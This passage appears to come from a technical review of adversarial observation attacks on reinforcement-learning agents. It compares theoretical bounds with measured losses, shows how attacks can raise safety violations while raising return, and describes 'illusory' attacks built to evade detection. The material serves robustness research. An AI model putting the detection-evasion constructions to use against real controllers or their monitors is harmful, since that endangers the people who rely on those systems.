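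The LunarLander PPO agent, by contrast, scored between 1.28 and 1.47 because the attacks raised its return. Mohan and colleagues explain that this agent had learned little, so perturbations sometimes helped it. Some defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones gave the DQN agent a score of about −2. But averaging the last three observations raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752.

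### Bound, certificate and measurement side by side

Calculating a theoretical bound on a tested agent's lost return requires the horizon, the discount, the range of the rewards and the largest change the attacker can cause in the action probabilities. The tests on four-legged robots give a horizon of 400 steps but not the change in action probabilities. Their reward formula also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the joint torques, so without a limit on the torques, the reward has no minimum and the largest possible loss is unknown.

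Two of the 2020 environments, Inverted Pendulum and Pong, can be compared. In Inverted Pendulum, an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, for up to 1,000 steps. In Pong, an agent gains or loses 1 at each goal until one side has 21. At about 100 steps per goal, a game with 21 goals takes about 2,100 steps.

The "bound" column gives δH(H+1)/2, from the section on attacks at every step, multiplied by the range of the single-step reward. It assumes γ = 1, and it uses δ = 1 because the agents are deterministic. "Relaxation" means the penalty used a proven upper limit on the change in the agent's action instead of a search for the worst false observation.

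| Agent | ε | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss | Certificate | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary | 1/255 | about 4.4 million | 42 | 0% of actions | 42 |
| Pong, penalty with search | 1/255 | about 4.4 million | 42 | 0% of actions | 0 |
| Pendulum, ordinary | 0.3 | 500,500 | 1,000 | none for the return | 908 |
| Pendulum, penalty with search | 0.3 | 500,500 | 1,000 | none for the return | 577 |
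| Pendulum, penalty with relaxation | 0.3 | 500,500 | 1,000 | none for the return | 0 |

The bound is vacuous in every row. It would still be vacuous with a discount γ below 1, because when δ = 1 the corrected version of Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives a bound 1/(1−γ) times the greatest possible discounted loss.

For the ordinary Pong agent, the worst-case gap is nevertheless known exactly, because the attack already causes the largest loss that the rules of the game allow. For the ordinary pendulum agent, the gap is between 908 and 1,000, apart from sampling error.

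Much less is known about the robust agents. The penalty Pong agent lost nothing to PGD, but the check on its actions failed at every step, so its worst-case gap could be anywhere from 0 to 42. The two Pong agents have the same clean score, bound and certification rate, and differ only in their results under attack. Certificates narrowed the range much further for some of the Freeway agents in the previous section.

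### Why the figures differ so much

Weak attackers explain part of the difference for robust agents, as the Ant results show, but they can't explain it for the ordinary pendulum agent, which loses almost all of its return while the bound allows a loss 551 times larger.

Like the car on the ditch road, this agent soon fails under attack, and the bound includes losses for the steps after the failure. The agent keeps the pole up for about 92 steps. Its one-step losses over those steps sum to 908, an average of about 9.9 per step, while the bound allows a loss of 1,000 at the first step, 999 at the second and so on.

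The chance to recover can also vary within one task. Schott and colleagues give the example of a grid with a narrow bridge. In open areas, many neighbouring states have similar futures, so even a severely wrong observation may reduce return only slightly, but on the bridge it can make crossing impossible.

Discounting can make the same attack look much milder. The pendulum agent's undiscounted return falls from 1,000 to 92, a loss of 91%. With γ = 0.99, the clean return is about 100 and the return from 92 steps is about 60, a loss of only 40%. Test scores are usually undiscounted, so they should not be compared directly with a discounted bound.

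Results also depend on the training run. At the same ε, SA-RL reduced an ordinary Hopper agent's return to 636 ± 9 in Sun and colleagues' tests and to 79 ± 2 in Li, Lv and colleagues' tests. The small standard deviations measure variation between episodes for one agent and one attacker, not how much the result would change if both were trained again.

Zhang and colleagues trained each DDPG agent 11 times and reported the one with the median return under attack. For PPO, they also plotted results from at least 15 training runs. *RoAd-RL* uses three seeds to vary the test episodes, but it has only one trained agent per algorithm in each environment, so it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from luck in training.

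Reporting only the best agent would make a defence look stronger than it is. If attacked returns are normally distributed across training runs with a standard deviation of 500, the best of 17 agents will on average score about 900 above the mean. Choosing the best of several trained attackers is legitimate, because one successful attacker is enough to prove that the damage is possible. But its damage should be measured on new episodes, because it may have looked strongest partly by luck.

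## Does lost return measure the real damage?

Lost return can miss much of the damage. An attack can raise an agent's return while making the agent break a safety limit at almost every step. Even when the reward accounts for the harm, an average over episodes can hide rare disasters, a short horizon can leave out late ones, and a strong discount can give them little weight. A bound on lost return also covers only the false observations in the perturbation set, and real disturbances may lie outside that set.

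### Higher return, more violations

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu and colleagues trained agents to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below an average of 5 per episode. In the Run tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running fast and incurs a safety cost at each step it spends outside its corridor or above a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for moving around a circle that lies partly outside the safe zone.

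They then compared an attack designed to lower the reward with one designed to raise it. Each table entry gives the average reward, then the average cost, over 50 episodes for each of five training seeds.

| Task | ε | No attack | Reward-lowering attack | Reward-raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 561, 0.2 | 497, 0 | 625, 184 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 346, 0 | 265, 0 | 359, 79 |
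| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 703, 1.3 | 498, 0.03 | 714, 121 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 187, 4.5 | 68, 1.2 | 232, 81 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 447, 1.3 | not reported | 296, 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 707, 4.6 | not reported | 122, 20 |

On Car-Run, the reward-lowering attack removed 64 units of reward and caused no violations. The reward-raising attack looks like an improvement when judged by the value gap, because it added 64 units of reward, but it caused a cost of 184 in an episode of about 200 steps.

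This can happen because an agent that obeys a safety limit gives up some reward. If an agent already earns the highest expected reward possible within the limit, any attack that raises that reward must also push its expected cost above the limit. Trained agents are only roughly optimal, but reward and cost rose together in four of the six tasks.

The attack was meant to raise the reward on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, but the reward fell. By the identity, an attack can't lower the discounted return if the actions it induces never have a lower average Q-value than the clean policy's actions. The attack relied on a learned Q-function, so errors in that function probably explain much of the drop.

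Zhang and colleagues' penalty on policy changes cut the cost under the reward-raising attack from 184 to 12 on Car-Run but left it at about 120 on Ant-Run. Agents trained against reward-raising or cost-raising attackers did better, with costs below 0.1 on Car-Run and between 1.6 and 5.3 on Ant-Run. Without an attack, they earned 10% to 15% less reward than the ordinary agents.

### Applying the identity to costs

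The proof of the identity works for any quantity that adds up over the steps, so one can replace the reward with a safety cost. Let V^c and Q^c be the expected future costs under the clean policy. Then

increase in expected cost = E^ν[ Σ_t γ^t · ( Σ_a π(a|ν_t(s_t))·Q^c_t(s_t,a) − V^c_t(s_t) ) ]

The distance-times-range bound also applies to cost, with the range of Q^c in place of the Q-range. If the cost per step is between 0 and 1, γ = 1, there are 200 steps and the distance is at most 0.001, an attack can raise the expected cost by at most 0.001 × 200 × 201/2 = 20.1. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of argument to derive their bounds on cost, described earlier.

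A limit on how much the action probabilities can change therefore limits both lost reward and added cost. A proof that the agent's action can't change also protects against both, but a guaranteed minimum return protects only against lost reward.

The bound on cost limits real damage only to the extent that the cost function measures it. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated car that incurs a cost of 1 for each step above 10 km/h, whether it is going 11 km/h or 50. A collision ends the episode and adds no cost, so a car that crashes early can have a lower total cost than one that keeps speeding.

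Early endings distorted the totals for one of the drones. When ε rose from 0.05 to 0.10, its average cost per episode fell from 54.8 to 43.2. But over the full range of ε, from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%.

Return was a poor indicator of these violations. The strongest attack on the simulated car lowered its return by only 4%, from 256.5 to 246.7, but raised its cost from 0.01 to 11.93. In another drone task, a weak attack lowered the return from a clean value of 1,137 to 829, a value gap of 308, with a cost of 8.7. A stronger attack lowered the return only to 964, a gap of 173, but its cost was 256, about thirty times as high.

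Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of the 20 runs without an attack and none of the 5 with random perturbations of the same size. They counted every step the robot missed after leaving the track as a violation, so that leaving early would not lower the violation count.

The same problem occurs in teams. Zhu and colleagues falsified the observations of three of the six agents in a simulated robot-hand task. For one training method, the attack raised the team's cost from 0 to 21.4 but barely changed its reward, which was 619 without the attack and 627 with it. Their upper bound on the cost added by one attacked step grows with the square of the number of attacked agents, so it is nine times as large for three agents as for one. The measured cost per episode grew less, from 8.3 with one attacked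 agent to 21.4 with three.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a larger ε did not always cause more harm. A worst-case attacker can't do less harm with a larger ε, so their attack must have missed observations that would have caused more harm.

### The same average, with and without disasters

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, and a driving agent earns 100 in every episode without an attack. A mild attack lowers every return to 99. A dangerous attack leaves 99% of episodes unchanged but makes the car drive off a cliff in the other 1%, for a return of 0. The value gap is 1 for both attacks, so no bound on the gap can distinguish them.

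A bound on the gap still limits the risk somewhat. If the gap is at most 1, this agent can lose its entire return in at most 1% of episodes, because otherwise its average loss would exceed 1. For a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day, that allows up to 100 crashes a day.

Ordinary tests can miss such an attack. A test of 50 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no crash, in which case the measured loss is 0.

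Risk-sensitive measures separate the two attacks by giving more weight to bad episodes. One such measure is the average return in the worst 1% of episodes, which is 99 under the mild attack and 0 under the dangerous one. The exponential measure that Li, Panda and Xiang certify also separates them, but the gap depends on its parameter β. With β = −0.1, the mild attack gives 99 and the dangerous one 46. With β = −0.01, the values are 99 and 98.3, so the gap almost disappears again.

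Another approach is to bound the probability of the disaster directly. Kumar and colleagues' theorem for agents with added noise applies to any event, including a crash that doesn't lower the return. If the noisy agent crashes in 0.1% of episodes without an attack, an attacker with a total budget of B = σ can raise that rate to at most 1.8%.

An average safety cost can also hide a disastrous episode. Liu and colleagues point out that their cost limit applies to the average over episodes, so a single episode may exceed it. An agent can meet a limit of 5 while incurring a cost of 100 in one episode out of 20 and none in the others.

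### Harm that comes late

With γ = 0.99, a loss at step 500 counts for 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, of the same loss at step 0. A crash at step 500 that destroys 100 units of reward adds less than 0.7 to the value gap. If the horizon is 400 steps, the crash adds nothing because the return doesn't include rewards after the horizon.

What this means in practice depends on how long a time step lasts. The four-legged robots in the earlier tests ran at 100 time steps per second, so they reached step 500 after five seconds. A program that makes one decision a day would take more than a year to get there.

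A higher γ accounts for late harm more fairly by giving it more weight. With γ = 0.999, a loss at step 500 counts for 61% of its undiscounted value. But this γ also makes the general infinite-horizon bound a hundred times larger, and therefore much weaker.

The horizon creates another problem because V_H is 0 in every state. A car that is heading for a wall at full speed when the last step ends has the same final value as a parked car. Adding a final reward g(s_H), for example −50 if the car can no longer stop in time, can fix this. The identity still holds with V_H = g, but the Q-ranges must then include differences in g.

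This works only if someone can judge how bad each final state is. If false temperature readings make a robot run its motors too hot, the damage may appear weeks later, and the state at step H may not record the wear.

### Disturbances outside the perturbation set

An agent trained to be robust may still fail when the image is slightly tilted. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari agents with simple changes to the whole image that required no knowledge of the agent's network. The table compares ordinary agents with agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty or with RADIAL. Each value is the agent's loss in score as a fraction of the largest possible loss, averaged over ten runs, so 1 means the lowest possible score.

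| Change | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, penalty | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, penalty | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rotations were only 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 3 degrees in Pong, and the shifts were one or two pixels in each direction. Robust training gave almost no protection against most of these changes. It didn't make the agents clearly worse either, since the ordinary agents also lost nearly all their return, and the penalty agent in BankHeist was almost unaffected by blur.

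Korkmaz nevertheless concludes that robust training makes agents more vulnerable to such changes. The main evidence comes from tests that varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255, ruined a robustly trained agent's score but hardly affected an ordinary agent.

These failures don't contradict the certificates, because the changes lie outside the perturbation sets. If a white ball on a black background moves by one pixel, a person might barely notice, but some pixels change by the full brightness range, which is 255 times the limit of 1/255 used in many tests.

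One argument for bounded sets is that a proof has to specify which observations it covers. A known sensor error can also justify the choice of set. Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both give sensor and estimation errors as reasons for theirs. This reasoning is convincing for a position sensor with a known accuracy, but less so for a camera, whose errors are rarely a separate small change to each pixel.

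Even a good sensor model leaves some cases uncovered. Suppose 99.9% of position readings are within ε of the truth, with independent errors. Then all 100 readings in an episode are within ε in only about 90% of episodes, and a certificate for ε does not cover the other 10%. Each sensor should also have its own limit, because a single ε is unrealistic when some numbers in the observation are distances in metres and others are angles.

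The theory doesn't require a limit on each pixel. B(s) could contain every version of a frame rotated by up to 3 degrees with its brightness changed by up to 20. The identity and the distance-times-range bound would still hold, and the attacker would choose only two numbers per frame instead of 7,056. But someone has to think of these changes in advance, and a proof for rotation and brightness doesn't cover blur.

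In their robot test, Fan and colleagues left the scene in front of the camera unchanged and altered the 130 numbers that the robot's policy received, most of which came from a neural network that compresses the camera image. A change of 0.1 in one of those numbers has no obvious physical equivalent. The attack assumes that someone has broken into the perception software. Such an intruder could send any observation, so the risk of detection may restrain them more than a limit of ε does.

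### Attackers who avoid detection

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) limit how detectable an attack is. They consider the probability distribution over everything the agent observes and does in an episode, and require the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution with and without the attack to stay below a chosen value. If the divergence is 0, no test based on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing. If it is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that a test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points.

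Their one-step example has two starting states, A and B, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The returns they report fit a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 0.5 for the right action in B and 0 for a wrong action, so the clean return is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the agent then observes A twice as often as it would without the attack.

An undetectable attacker always shows the agent B when the true state is A, and shows it A half the time when the true state is B. The agent then observes A with probability 1/3, as it would without an attack. It acts correctly only when the true state is B and it observes B. This also has probability 1/3, so its return is 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6. An attack with a divergence of 0 can therefore remove five sixths of the return.

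This kind of attack depends on randomness in the environment. If the starting state is fixed and each action has only one possible result, a detector with an accurate model of the environment can predict every observation. Any false observation then risks detection, even if it differs from the true one by a single pixel.

Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent can't measure its true reward while it is in use. An operator who can measure it would notice the drop from 1 to 1/6, but would get no warning from an attack that raises the reward. Liu and colleagues argue that speed and progress are often easy to monitor, while a safety violation may go unnoticed until a collision. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the safety cost that the agent's model predicts with the cost that sensors record.

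Such a monitor also has to be quick. Fan and colleagues' robot stayed on the track for a median of 93 steps under attack, so a monitor that needed 100 steps of data would have raised the alarm too late in about half of the runs.
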